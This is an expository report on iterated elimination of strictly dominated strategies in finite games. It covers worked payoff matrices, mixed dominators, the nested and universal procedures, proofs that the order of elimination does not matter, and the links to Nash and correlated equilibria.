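# Iterated strict dominance in finite games: the surviving actions, how to compute them, and when they solve the game

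## Finite games, payoffs and dominated actions

Iterated strict dominance is a game theory procedure for finding which choices remain reasonable when several people choose at once and each person's result depends on everyone's choices. It removes every option with an alternative that does better no matter what the other players do, repeats the test on the smaller game that remains, and stops when no more options can be removed. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, list voting, auctions, market design and competition between a few large firms among its applications. The first round assumes only that nobody picks an option that is certain to do worse than another. Later rounds also require assumptions about what the players think about each other.

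### Players, actions and payoffs

A finite game has a finite set of players and, for each player $i$, a finite set of actions $A_i$ and a payoff function $u_i$. An action profile $a$ lists one action per player, and $u_i$ assigns a number to each profile. A profile can be split into player $i$'s own action $a_i$ and everybody else's actions $a_{-i}$, so that the payoff is written $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$. Players choose simultaneously, or at least without seeing each other's choices. Many authors call an action a "pure strategy", or simply a "strategy".

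Higher payoffs are better, and they already account for everything the player cares about, including money, years in prison, a bad conscience and sympathy for the other player. So the objection that real people are not selfish applies to the choice of payoffs rather than to the analysis of the game.

With two players the payoffs fit into a table, the payoff matrix. One player picks the row, the other the column, and each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each suspect can stay silent (C, for cooperating with the other suspect) or inform (D, for defecting). Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, uses these numbers:

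| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Row informs while Column stays silent, Row gets 3 and Column gets 0. Games with more players need tables with more dimensions, and these grow quickly. A game with ten players and two actions each has 1,024 profiles and 10,240 payoffs.

A player can also randomise. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over the player's actions, and an action is the special case that puts probability 1 in one place. When players randomise independently, the expected payoff weights each profile's payoff by the probability of that profile:

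$$u_i(x) = \sum_{a} u_i(a) \prod_{j} x_j(a_j)$$

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If Column shows heads with probability $\tfrac34$, heads earns Row $\tfrac34 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ on average and tails earns $-\tfrac12$. Tossing a fair coin earns Row 0, the average of the two. In any finite game, as Nash (1951) pointed out in *Non-Cooperative Games*, the expected payoff is linear in each player's own mixture, so a mixed strategy earns the average of what its actions earn, weighted by their probabilities. A mixture therefore can't do better than the best action in it, given what the others are doing.

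### Beliefs, best responses and equilibrium

Row doesn't usually know what Column will do. A belief is a probability distribution over the others' action profiles, and a best response to a belief is an action with the highest expected payoff under it. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where:

| | F | B |
|---|---|---|
| F | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

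Let $p$ be the probability Row assigns to Column choosing F. Row expects $2p$ from F and $1-p$ from B, so F is a best response when $p \ge \tfrac13$ and B is a best response when $p \le \tfrac13$. If $p = \tfrac14$, Row expects 0.5 from F and 0.75 from B, and so chooses B even though F is Row's favourite evening.

The usual theory allows a player's beliefs to be probabilities rather than certainties, and this can affect whether an action is ever a best response. In another of Apt's examples, Row has three actions and Column has two. Row's first action yields 2 against Column's first action and 0 against the second, Row's second action yields 0 and 2 respectively, and Row's third yields 1 against either. If Row is certain of Column's choice, the third action is never a best response. If Row thinks Column's two actions are equally likely, all three of Row's actions have an expected payoff of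 1, so the third is a best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, possibly mixed, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by deviating alone. The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria in actions, one with both players at F and one with both at B. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite place with probability two thirds. Each player's expected payoff is then two thirds, which is less than either would get if both went to the other player's favourite place. Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in actions, because one player always wants to switch, but it has a mixed equilibrium in which both players toss fair coins. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

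Dominance, the idea on which the rest builds, requires no belief about what the other players will do. A best response requires only some such belief, which may be false, while equilibrium requires each player's belief to be correct.

### Strict dominance

Action $b_i$ strictly dominates action $a_i$ if

$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } a_{-i}.$$

That is, whatever the others do, player $i$ gets more from $b_i$ than from $a_i$. The dominating strategy may also be mixed, in which case its expected payoff replaces the left-hand side. The others' mixed strategies don't need a separate check, because if $b_i$ does better against each of their action profiles, it does better against any average of them.

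In the Prisoner's Dilemma, checking for strict dominance takes two comparisons per player. If Column stays silent, Row gets 3 from informing and 2 from silence. If Column informs, Row gets 1 from informing and 0 from silence. So informing (D) strictly dominates silence (C) for Row, and the same holds for Column because the game is symmetric. (D, D) is the only profile without a strictly dominated action. It is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer (C, C).

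The conflict between individual and joint interest can be much worse with more players. Apt describes an $n$-player version in which each player gets $k$ for every other player who cooperates, plus a bonus $l$ for defecting, where $l$ is positive but smaller than $k(n-1)$. With two players, $k=2$ and $l=1$, this is the table above. With five players and the same $k$ and $l$, each player gets 8 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Yet each player still gains 1 by defecting, however many others cooperate.

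Small changes in payoffs can reverse which action dominates. Sgroi's lecture slides, *Dominant Strategies*, give the suspects payoffs in years of prison: −2 each if both stay silent, −4 each if both inform, and −1 for a lone informer whose partner gets −5. Informing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does. Suppose that other criminals punish informers, and that the punishment is as bad as $v$ extra years. If $v$ exceeds 1, silence strictly dominates informing, so suspects who find the threat credible both stay silent and nobody has to carry it out.

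An action that strictly dominates all of a player's other actions is strictly dominant. A player has at most one, and in most games has none, as in the Battle of the Sexes. But an action can be strictly dominated even when no action is dominant. In another of Sgroi's games, the column player chooses among L, C and R against an opponent with three actions. Against those actions, in order, L gives the column player payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, C gives 1, 4 and 6, and R gives 2, 6 and 8. R always gives a higher payoff than C, so C is strictly dominated. L does better than R against the opponent's first action and worse against the other two, so neither dominates the other. This is the common case, which is why the analysis looks for dominated actions to remove rather than for a dominant action.

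The test uses only the player's own payoffs. The opponent's payoffs matter only for working out which actions the opponent will avoid. When the dominator is an action, only the order of the payoffs matters. If Row's 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma became 300, D would still dominate C. When the dominator is mixed, the sizes of the payoffs also matter, because the test uses their averages.

### Why no belief can justify a strictly dominated action

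Suppose $b_i$ strictly dominates $a_i$, and let $\mu$ be any belief about the others. The expected advantage of $b_i$ over $a_i$ is

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\bigr].$$

Every bracket is positive. The weights $\mu(a_{-i})$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so at least one is positive, which makes the weighted sum of the brackets positive. Hence $b_i$ has a higher expected payoff than $a_i$ under $\mu$. Since $\mu$ could have been any belief, $a_i$ is never a best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both brackets equal 1, so D is better than C by exactly 1, whatever a suspect believes the other will do.

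The argument also works when the dominating strategy is mixed. Under any belief, the mixture has a higher expected payoff than $a_i$, and some action in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture itself. That action therefore beats $a_i$, though which action does so may depend on the belief.

The argument assumes that the same $\mu$ weights the payoffs of both actions. A suspect who reasoned "the other one thinks as I do, so whatever I choose, we will both have chosen" would compare 2 from mutual silence with 1 from mutual informing, and would stay silent. The standard theory excludes this reasoning by treating the others' choices as fixed, though unknown, when a player decides. Anyone who rejects this treatment disagrees with the argument at its first step, before any repetition. Given the assumption, the conclusion follows with no further condition on the player's beliefs.

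No Nash equilibrium gives positive probability to a strictly dominated action, because players in an equilibrium use only best responses and a strictly dominated action is never a best response.

### Weak dominance

Action $b_i$ weakly dominates $a_i$ if

$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } a_{-i},$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $a_{-i}$. So $b_i$ never does worse and sometimes does better. Strict dominance satisfies this definition too, but people who call an action "weakly dominated" usually mean that there is a tie somewhere. The smallest interesting example has a single good cell:

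| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 from a and 0 from b if the opponent plays a, and gets 0 from either action if the opponent plays b. So a weakly dominates b for each player, but the tie against b rules out strict dominance.

Let $p$ be the probability that a player assigns to the other choosing a. Then a has expected payoff $p$ and b has expected payoff 0, so a is the only best response unless $p = 0$, when both actions are best responses. The earlier proof does not apply here because some brackets in its sum are now zero, and a belief can place all its weight on them. In general, a weakly dominated action can be a best response only to a belief that gives probability zero to every case in which the dominator does strictly better.

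If both players choose b, neither gains by switching alone, so (b, b) is a Nash equilibrium, even though both would be better off at (a, a) and neither risks anything by playing a. Nash includes this game as an example in his paper, lists both equilibria, and remarks that (b, b) illustrates instability. Whether a rational player may choose b depends on whether a rational player may be completely certain that the other will not choose a. Strict dominance avoids that question, which is a good reason to begin with it. Repeatedly removing weakly dominated actions also raises another problem, because the result can depend on the order of removal.

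### Where the repeated procedure comes from

The idea of repeating the test is about as old as the equilibrium concept. Nash remarked in 1951 that eliminating some of one player's strategies may make it possible to eliminate some of another's, and he used dominance to reduce a three-player poker game before solving it. Histories more often begin with David Gale's work of 1953 and with *Games and Decisions* (1957), by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which was the field's basic primer for at least two decades, according to a retrospective in Citation Classic. Gale studied games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. Such games can be solved by working backwards from the last moves, and Gale found it "somewhat surprising" that successive elimination in the payoff table gives the same solution, as Gurvich quotes in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination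 of strategies*. The dominance in that result is weak, since two plans that differ only at one position give the same payoff whenever play doesn't reach that position. The term "dominance solvable" gained currency through Moulin's *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes* (1979), which applied successive elimination to voting rules and offered solvability as a milder demand than strategy-proofness, the requirement that no voter ever gain by misreporting a preference. The relevant dominance is weak in voting too, because a single ballot seldom changes the outcome and ties between strategies are therefore common. Later authors also apply the term to the strict procedure, where it describes a game in which iterated strict dominance leaves one action per player. Milgrom and Roberts's *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990) named the survivors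 of the strict procedure "serially undominated" strategies, whether or not only one profile remains, and Crescenzi's *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (2025) still uses that name.

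## How iterated elimination works and which set it leaves

Each round of iterated strict dominance leaves a smaller payoff matrix, and the next round tests the remaining actions in that matrix alone. Let $X_i$ be the set of actions that player $i$ still has, and let $X$ be the product of these sets, which contains every profile of remaining actions. With two players, $X$ is the table that remains after crossing out whole rows and columns, never single cells.

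### The procedure as an operator

One round turns $X$ into a product $D(X)$ that is smaller or the same. Player $i$ keeps the action $a_i \in X_i$ unless some mixed strategy $x_i$ over $X_i$ satisfies

$$u_i(x_i, a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } a_{-i} \in X_{-i}.$$

This is ordinary strict dominance with $X$ in place of the full game. The inequality has to hold only against actions the other players still have, so an action can survive one round and be removed in the next. All players' actions are tested at the same time in each round, so a removal affects the other players' tests only from the next round on.

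The procedure starts with all actions, $A^0 = A$, and applies the operator again and again, so that $A^{k+1} = D(A^k)$. The serially undominated set consists of whatever survives every round:

$$S = \bigcap_{k \ge 0} A^k.$$

An action outside $S$ is an iteratively dominated action.

In a finite game no round can take away a player's last action. Pick any profile $a_{-i}$ of the others' remaining actions. Some action in $X_i$ earns the most against it. No mixture over $X_i$ can do better than that action against $a_{-i}$, so the action passes the test. Player $i$ can therefore lose at most $|A_i| - 1$ actions over the whole procedure. Since every round before the procedure stops removes at least one action, it stops after at most

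$$\sum_i \bigl(|A_i| - 1\bigr)$$

rounds. For two players with three actions each, the limit is four rounds. For ten players with two actions each it is ten.

Many games finish sooner because one round can remove several actions. In a 3×3 example from Apt's primer, each player loses an action in the first round, Row loses another in the second and Column loses another in the third, so four removals take three rounds. The Battle of the Sexes and Matching Pennies have no dominated actions, so $S$ is the whole game.

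The argument that every player keeps at least one action requires a best action against $a_{-i}$, which may not exist in an infinite game. The lecture notes *Strict Dominance* give an example in which each player names a natural number and receives that number as the payoff. Every number is strictly dominated by the next, so removing all dominated actions in a single round leaves none.

### A game worked in full

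In the following game, Row chooses among T, M and B, and Column among L, C and R. One of Column's payoffs, $x$, can vary.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| M | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, $x$ |

Suppose first that $x = 0$. Against T, M and B respectively, C gives Column payoffs of 2, 2 and 1, while R gives 1, 0 and 0. C therefore strictly dominates R, and the first round eliminates R. It eliminates no other action, because each of Row's actions is the best one against some column (M against L, T against C, B against R), and L is Column's best action against B.

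B survived the first round because it earns 4 against R. With R eliminated, B earns 1 against both L and C, while T earns 2 and 3 and M earns 3 and 2. T and M each strictly dominate B, so B is eliminated in the second round. L survives this round because B is still in the table when Column's actions are tested, and L earns 3 against B.

In the third round, Column faces only T and M. L earns 1 and C earns 2 against either action, so L is eliminated. Against C alone, T earns Row 3 and M earns 2, so M is eliminated in the fourth round. This leaves only (T, C), with payoffs of 3 for Row and 2 for Column. Elimination takes four rounds, the maximum for a game of this size.

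Row's payoffs alone do not suggest this result. If Row thought Column equally likely to choose each of the three columns, T would be the worst action, with an expected payoff of $\tfrac53$ against 2 for both M and B. T survives because Column's payoffs eliminate first R, where T earns nothing, and later L, where M does better than T. B is strictly dominated only after R is removed, and L only after B is removed, so if R had survived the first round, every other action would have survived too.

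### When only a mixture dominates

Raising $x$ to 2 prevents the first elimination in that chain, at least when actions are compared only with other actions. R now gives Column payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 against T, M and B. C no longer dominates R, because C gives only 1 against B. L gives 1, 1 and 3, which beats R against M and B but ties with it against T. So L weakly dominates R, and no action strictly dominates it. While R remains, no other action can be eliminated, for the reasons given above. The procedure therefore removes nothing, and all nine profiles survive.

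Suppose instead that Column plays L with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. This mixture earns

- against T: $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 1.4$, where R earns 1;
- against M: $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 1.4$, where R earns 0;
- against B: $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 2.2$, where R earns 2.

The mixture strictly dominates R. Eliminating R also removes $x$, so the remaining rounds are the same as before, and the procedure again ends at (T, C) after four rounds. Testing only for dominance by pure actions would leave nine profiles instead of one.

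Many weights other than 0.6 and 0.4 also work. If Column plays L with probability $q$ and C otherwise, the mixture earns $2 - q$ against T and M and $1 + 2q$ against B. It beats R against every row if $2 - q > 1$ and $1 + 2q > 2$, which holds for any $q$ strictly between one half and one. With a general $x$ in place of 2, the second condition becomes $1 + 2q > x$. C alone dominates R if $x$ is below 1, a mixture dominates R if $x$ is below 3, and R survives if $x$ is 3 or more. In larger games, a linear program finds suitable weights or shows that none exist.

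The mixture rules out R even if Column never randomizes, because its strict dominance over R implies that, whatever Column believes, L or C is better than R. To check this directly, let $t$ and $b$ be the probabilities that Column assigns to T and B. Then L has expected payoff $1 + 2b$ and R has $t + 2b$, so L is better than R unless $t = 1$. If Column is certain of T, L and R tie at 1, but C earns 2.

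In a small example from Apt's primer, Row's three actions give payoffs of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) against Column's two actions. If these pairs are plotted as points, the mixtures of the first two actions form the line segment between (2, 0) and (0, 2). The third action lies below that segment, so some mixture beats it in both coordinates. Suppose the third action instead gives $c$ against either column. If $c = 0.9$, the even mixture dominates it, because that mixture gives 1 against either column. If $c = 1.1$, no mixture dominates it. Row ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, with the third action between the other two in each column, so the ranking alone does not determine whether a mixture dominates an action.

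### Two sets and one name

This difference makes the name "serially undominated" ambiguous. Milgrom and Roberts defined it using dominance by actions only. They noted that most treatments also allow dominance by mixed strategies. They called the set that survives this broader test the "dominance solution", and called a game dominance solvable when that set is a single profile. In the game with $x = 2$, their serially undominated set contains all nine profiles, while their dominance solution contains only (T, C).

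Their choice suits the supermodular games they studied, in which, roughly, a player gains more from raising an action when the others raise theirs, as when a firm's rivals raise their prices. They wanted their analysis to compare only payoffs at action profiles, so that it would still apply after a change in the payoff scale. They also proved that in such games the highest and lowest profiles in the larger set are both Nash equilibria. Mixed dominators never remove equilibrium actions, so they can only remove actions between those two profiles. In other games they can make a much greater difference, as the example with $x = 2$ shows.

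Later papers differ on whether mixed strategies count as dominators. Crescenzi also considers only dominance by actions, in a setting that allows infinitely many players and actions. In this report, "serially undominated set" always means $S$, the set that remains when mixed strategies can also eliminate actions, and "by actions only" refers to the larger set that remains when they can't.

### Whether removed actions can still dominate

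The operator $D$ also restricts dominators to the actions that player $i$ still has. One could instead allow removed actions as dominators, since a player who has ruled out an action can still physically take it. Crescenzi calls the first version "nested" and the second "universal", and lists the textbooks by Osborne and Rubinstein, by Fudenberg and Tirole, and by Myerson among those that use the nested one. Milgrom and Roberts used a form of the universal one.

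Apt (2007), in *Relative Strength of Strategy Elimination Procedures*, proves that the universal and nested versions leave the same set in finite games, both for dominance by actions only and for dominance by mixtures, because a removed action always has a replacement that is at least as good. Suppose some mixture over player $i$'s original actions dominates $a_i$ against the others' remaining actions. Among all mixtures that do at least as well as this one against each remaining profile of the others, consider one with the highest total payoff over those profiles. It can't give any weight to a removed action, because some mixture dominated that action against all the profiles the others had when it was removed, which include all the profiles they have now, and shifting the weight to that mixture would raise the total. The best mixture therefore uses only actions that are still in the game,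 and it dominates $a_i$, so the nested version can also remove any action that the universal version removes.

In infinite games there may be no best mixture, and then the two versions can disagree. In the game of naming a number, for example, one can remove every number except 0, because each is worse than some larger number. Under the nested version, 0 then survives, since nothing remains to dominate it. Under the universal version, 1 still dominates 0, so no number survives. Crescenzi shows that the two versions agree, as they do in finite games, in two large classes of infinite games. One consists of games with compact action sets (a closed interval, for instance) and upper semicontinuous payoffs, which roughly means that payoffs never jump down at a limit. The other includes the supermodular games of Milgrom and Roberts. In all these cases one can ignore removed actions in later rounds,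 which saves work.

The universal version is still useful in proofs because it is monotonic, which means that enlarging the starting set never removes an action from the result. The nested version lacks this property. In Apt's example, Row has two actions, A and B, with payoffs of 1 and 0, and Column has only one action. The nested version removes B from the full game but keeps it in the smaller game where B is Row's only action.

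Since the two versions agree in finite games, we can describe $S$ without mentioning rounds, as the largest self-supporting set. A product set $X$ is self-supporting if no mixture over a player's original actions strictly dominates any action in $X_i$ against $X_{-i}$. $S$ is self-supporting because if a mixture of original actions dominated one of its actions, a mixture of surviving actions would too, and the procedure would have continued. $S$ also contains every other self-supporting set $X$. Any such $X$ lies inside $A^0$, and if it lies inside $A^k$, the next round can't remove any of its actions, because a mixture that dominated one of them against $A^k_{-i}$ would also dominate it against the smaller $X_{-i}$.

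Several facts follow almost at once:

- The actions that players use with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium form a self-supporting set, since each is a best response to what the others do within that set. So elimination never loses an equilibrium.
- It doesn't create one either. Given an equilibrium of the reduced game, take a player's best response in the original game to what the others do there. No round can have removed it, since its dominator would have been a better response. The player could therefore have chosen it in the reduced game, and gains nothing by switching to it.
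- $S$ lies inside the set that survives elimination by actions only. If no mixture dominates an action in $S$, then no single action does.

The last of these claims needs an argument, even though it looks obvious, because Apt shows that its counterpart for weak dominance is false. Under weak dominance, allowing mixed dominators can leave actions that elimination by pure dominators alone would have removed.

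### Eliminating mixed strategies themselves

So far mixtures have served only to remove actions. If players can randomise, as they do in many Nash equilibria, a mixed strategy is also a possible choice and can itself be dominated. A mixture that gives weight to a dominated action is dominated, because the player does better by moving that weight to the strategy that dominates the action. A mixture can be dominated even when none of its actions are.

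In the picture with payoffs (2, 0), (0, 2) and $(c, c)$, this happens when $c$ lies between 1 and 2. Each of the first two actions is then the best response to one of the columns, so neither is strictly dominated. But choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average payoff of 1 against either column, which is less than $c$, so the third action strictly dominates the coin toss.

Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, ask how much longer elimination takes when it applies to mixed strategies. The procedure starts from all of a player's mixtures, and each round removes those that some remaining mixture beats against every remaining mixture of the others. Even a finite game has infinitely many mixtures, so the counting argument used for actions no longer guarantees that the procedure ever stops. In their example, Row chooses among U, M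 and D, and Row's payoffs are these:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| M | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Playing L gives Column a payoff of 0 against U, 4 against M and 1 against D. Playing C gives 4, 0 and 1 against the same actions, and playing R always gives 0.

For actions, the procedure takes a single round. An even mixture of L and C strictly dominates R, because R always gives Column 0 and the mixture gives 2 against U, 2 against M and 1 against D. Neither L nor C strictly dominates R alone, since L also gives 0 against U and C also gives 0 against M. Once R is eliminated, every remaining action is a best response to some belief. For Row, U is best against L, M is best against C, and D is best if L and C are equally likely, when it gives 2.1 and U and M each give 2.

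Among mixtures, the first round removes all those that give weight to R, but none of Row's. Suppose one of Row's mixtures dominated another. It would have to do better against both L and C. The payoffs against L and C sum to 4 for U and for M, and to 4.2 for D, so the better mixture must give more weight to D. But against R, U and M each yield 4 and D yields only 2.1, so more weight on D means a lower payoff there. Therefore, none of Row's mixtures can dominate another while R is in the game.

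Once R is gone, that obstacle disappears. Row can now improve any mixture that gives weight to both U and M by moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from each of them to D. Against L, this loses $4\varepsilon$, because U yields 4 and M yields 0, and gains $2 \cdot 2.1\varepsilon = 4.2\varepsilon$ from D. The net gain is $0.2\varepsilon$, and it is the same against C, so the second round removes every mixture that uses both U and M. Mixtures of U and D survive, as do mixtures of M and D. Nothing more can be eliminated after that, so the elimination of mixtures ends in round two, one round after the elimination of actions.

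Beliefs also explain the result. A mixture is a best response only if all its actions tie for best. If Row is sure that Column won't choose R, U and M tie only when L and C are equally likely, and D is then better than both. If Row gives R a probability above 5 percent and splits the rest evenly between L and C, U and M tie for best, so tossing a coin between them is reasonable.

Echenique and Friedenberg proved that if the elimination of actions ends in round $M$, the elimination of mixtures ends in round $M$ or round $M+1$. The proof compares the two procedures round by round. After $m$ rounds, the surviving mixtures use only actions that have survived $m$ rounds of ordinary elimination, and each of those actions, played with probability 1, is itself a surviving mixture. One mixture therefore beats another against every surviving mixture of the other players exactly when it does so against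 all their surviving actions. If the mixture that does this was eliminated in an earlier round, a surviving one can take its place. The test for mixtures in round $m+1$ therefore depends only on which actions survived round $m$. Since the set of actions stops changing after round $M$, the test in round $M+2$ repeats the one in round $M+1$ and eliminates nothing new. The elimination of mixtures can't end before round $M$, because some action is eliminated in that round.

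In a footnote to *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, Viossat (2011) had already called it "easily shown" that, in finite games, eliminating mixed strategies gives the same result as eliminating actions and then removing dominated mixtures in one round. Echenique and Friedenberg prove this, match the rounds of the two procedures, and extend the result to games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs. In practice, one can therefore find $S$ first, then compare the mixtures over each player's surviving actions once, checking them only against the others' surviving actions.

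Viossat's own example needs the extra round straight away. In a symmetric game with three actions, the first pays (3, 0, 0) against the opponent's three actions in order, the second (0, 3, 0) and the third (2, 2, 1). Each action is the best response to itself, so no action can be eliminated. But an even mixture of the first two pays (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the third action pays more against every opposing action. Viossat was interested in large populations where each member plays one action and successful actions spread. Under a certain class of dynamics, eliminating this mixture implies that the product of the first two actions' population shares tends to zero, so the two can't both persist.

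Echenique and Friedenberg are concerned with what an observer can infer about Row's reasoning. Someone who sees Row play U in their 3×3 game can't tell whether Row chose U outright, which is compatible with any number of rounds of elimination, or tossed a coin between U and M, which is compatible with only one round. The problem doesn't arise when elimination leaves one action per player, because the players then have nothing to mix. In the T, M and B game with $x$ below 3, elimination of actions and elimination of mixtures both end in round four.

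## Why the order of strict elimination does not matter

The procedure as defined removes every dominated action in every round. Someone working through a payoff matrix by hand may instead cross out one row, turn to the columns, and only later notice another row that could have been removed at the start. In a finite game, every sequence of strict eliminations that continues until no dominated action remains still ends in the same set, $S$.

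To state this exactly, let a step from a game $X$ to a smaller game $Y$ remove one or more of the actions that are strictly dominated in $X$, but not necessarily all of them. A sequence of steps is complete when its last game has no dominated action. The following game, modelled on the 3×3 example in Apt's primer but with different payoffs, allows several complete sequences:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
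| T | 5, 1 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
| C | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |

At the start, only B and R are dominated. T and C each dominate B, and M dominates R. C ties with T against R, so C can be eliminated only after R. L ties with M against both C and B, so L can be eliminated only after both of those rows. B can be eliminated before R, together with R, between R and C, together with C, or after C. All five sequences end at (T, M).

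If we eliminate C before B, we lose one of the two actions that dominated B. T still dominates B, so we can still eliminate B and the result doesn't change. Most of the proof shows that a finite game always has such a replacement.

### The proof for dominance by actions

Suppose $b_i$ strictly dominates $a_i$ in $X$. If another action in $X$ strictly dominates $b_i$, it also strictly dominates $a_i$, because it gives a higher payoff than $b_i$ against every profile of the other players' actions in $X$. We can then replace $b_i$ with that action and repeat this step. Each replacement raises the payoff against every such profile, so no action appears twice. Since the player has finitely many actions, the process stops at some $c_i$ that strictly dominates $a_i$ and that no action in $X$ strictly dominates.

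Now take any step from $X$ to $Y$ that leaves $a_i$ in place. A step removes only dominated actions, so $c_i$ is still in $Y$. The others have at most the profiles they had before, so $c_i$ still does better than $a_i$ against all of them. Hence $a_i$ is still dominated in $Y$, and a player who could have removed it earlier can still remove it later. (Weak dominance lacks this property, since a removal can delete the only profile at which the dominator did strictly better, and there the order can change the result.)

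We still have to show that all complete sequences end in the same set. We use induction on the number of actions in the game. If $X$ has no dominated action, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let $D(X)$ be the game that remains after removing all the dominated actions of $X$ at once, and let $Y$ be the result of any first step. Every dominated action of $X$ that is still in $Y$ is dominated there too, so either $Y$ equals $D(X)$ or one further step leads from $Y$ to $D(X)$. Since $Y$ has fewer actions than $X$, by induction all complete sequences from $Y$ end in the same set. One of them passes through $D(X)$, so every complete sequence from $X$ ends where the sequences from $D(X)$ end. Starting from the whole game and removing all dominated actions at every step leads to $S$, so every other complete sequence leads there too.

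Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel proved the theorem for dominance by actions in *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies* (1990), and Mark Stegeman proved it independently in the same year. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel sought general conditions for a unique result, and their abstract already lists strict dominance among the "well-known cases". They let a step remove an action only if its dominator survived that step. This restriction excludes no eliminations in a finite game, because $c_i$ always survives.

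Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, replaces the induction with Newman's Lemma (1942). Under this lemma, every object has exactly one final form if no sequence of reductions can continue forever and any two single reductions of the same object can lead back to a common result. One then only has to check, for each notion of dominance, that a dominated action stays dominated after a step. This check also covers the repeated removal of actions that are never best responses. In *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* (2004), Apt had already shown that one can break any strict elimination into removals of single actions. One can therefore delete each dominated action as soon as one finds it.

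### When the dominator is a mixture

The search for an undominated dominator compares one action with another, so it doesn't apply directly to mixtures. A mixture may rely on actions that the same step removes. Suppose Row has four actions, with these payoffs against Column's two:

| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 4 |
| s | 1 | 2 |
| t | 2 | 1 |

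Playing P with probability 0.4 and s with probability 0.6 gives payoffs of 2.2 and 1.2, which strictly dominates t. Playing Q with probability 0.4 and t with probability 0.6 gives 1.2 and 2.2, which strictly dominates s. A single step may therefore remove both s and t, even though the mixture that dominates t uses s and the mixture that dominates s uses t.

We can solve this problem by replacing s, in the mixture that beats t, with the mixture that beats s. The result puts 0.4 on P, 0.24 on Q and 0.36 on t itself, and it gives payoffs of 2.32 and 1.32, which are higher than t's. Since this result is an average of t and a mixture of P and Q, it can beat t only if the mixture of P and Q beats t on its own. Dropping t and rescaling leaves P with probability 0.625 and Q with probability 0.375. This mixture gives payoffs of 2.5 and 1.5, and it uses only actions that survive.

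Apt turns this into a general argument. Let $t_1, \dots, t_k$ be the actions that a step removes. We start with a mixture that dominates $t_1$ and drop any weight it gives to $t_1$. Then we take a mixture that dominates $t_2$, replace $t_1$ in it by the mixture just found, and drop any weight on $t_2$. Continuing in this way, we find a dominator for each $t_j$ that uses none of $t_1, \dots, t_j$. For any other dominated action, we start from its dominator and replace $t_1$, then $t_2$, and so on. No replacement brings back an action already replaced, so the final mixture uses only survivors. Dominance by mixtures therefore also persists after a step, and the same induction applies.

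Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proved the mixed case in their 1994 textbook with a different argument. *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) explains that any complete sequence leaves exactly the rationalizable actions, which are best responses to beliefs confined to actions justified in the same way. That definition doesn't depend on any sequence of removals, so the order and speed of elimination can't affect the result. The substitution argument is more elementary because it avoids the theorem about equilibria in strictly competitive games that the textbook proof uses.

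### Equilibria before and after elimination

In finite games, strict elimination preserves the set of correlated equilibria as well as the set of Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an action profile from a known distribution $\pi$ and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by departing from the recommendation. In the Battle of the Sexes, the mediator could toss a fair coin and send both people to F or both to B. Each then has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with two thirds in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so players learn nothing about the others' recommendations from their own.

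Let $\pi$ be a correlated equilibrium of $X$, and suppose it recommends a strictly dominated action $a_i$ with positive probability. A player who hears this recommendation has some belief about what the others heard. No strictly dominated action is a best response to any belief, so the player gains by deviating. This contradicts the definition of correlated equilibrium, so $\pi$ gives dominated actions zero probability. After a step to $Y$, $\pi$ is still a correlated equilibrium because the players have fewer possible deviations. Repeating the argument at each step shows that no iteratively dominated action ever has positive probability. The conclusion depends on players hearing their recommendation before they decide whether to follow it. Weaker equilibrium concepts without this feature can give dominated actions positive probability.

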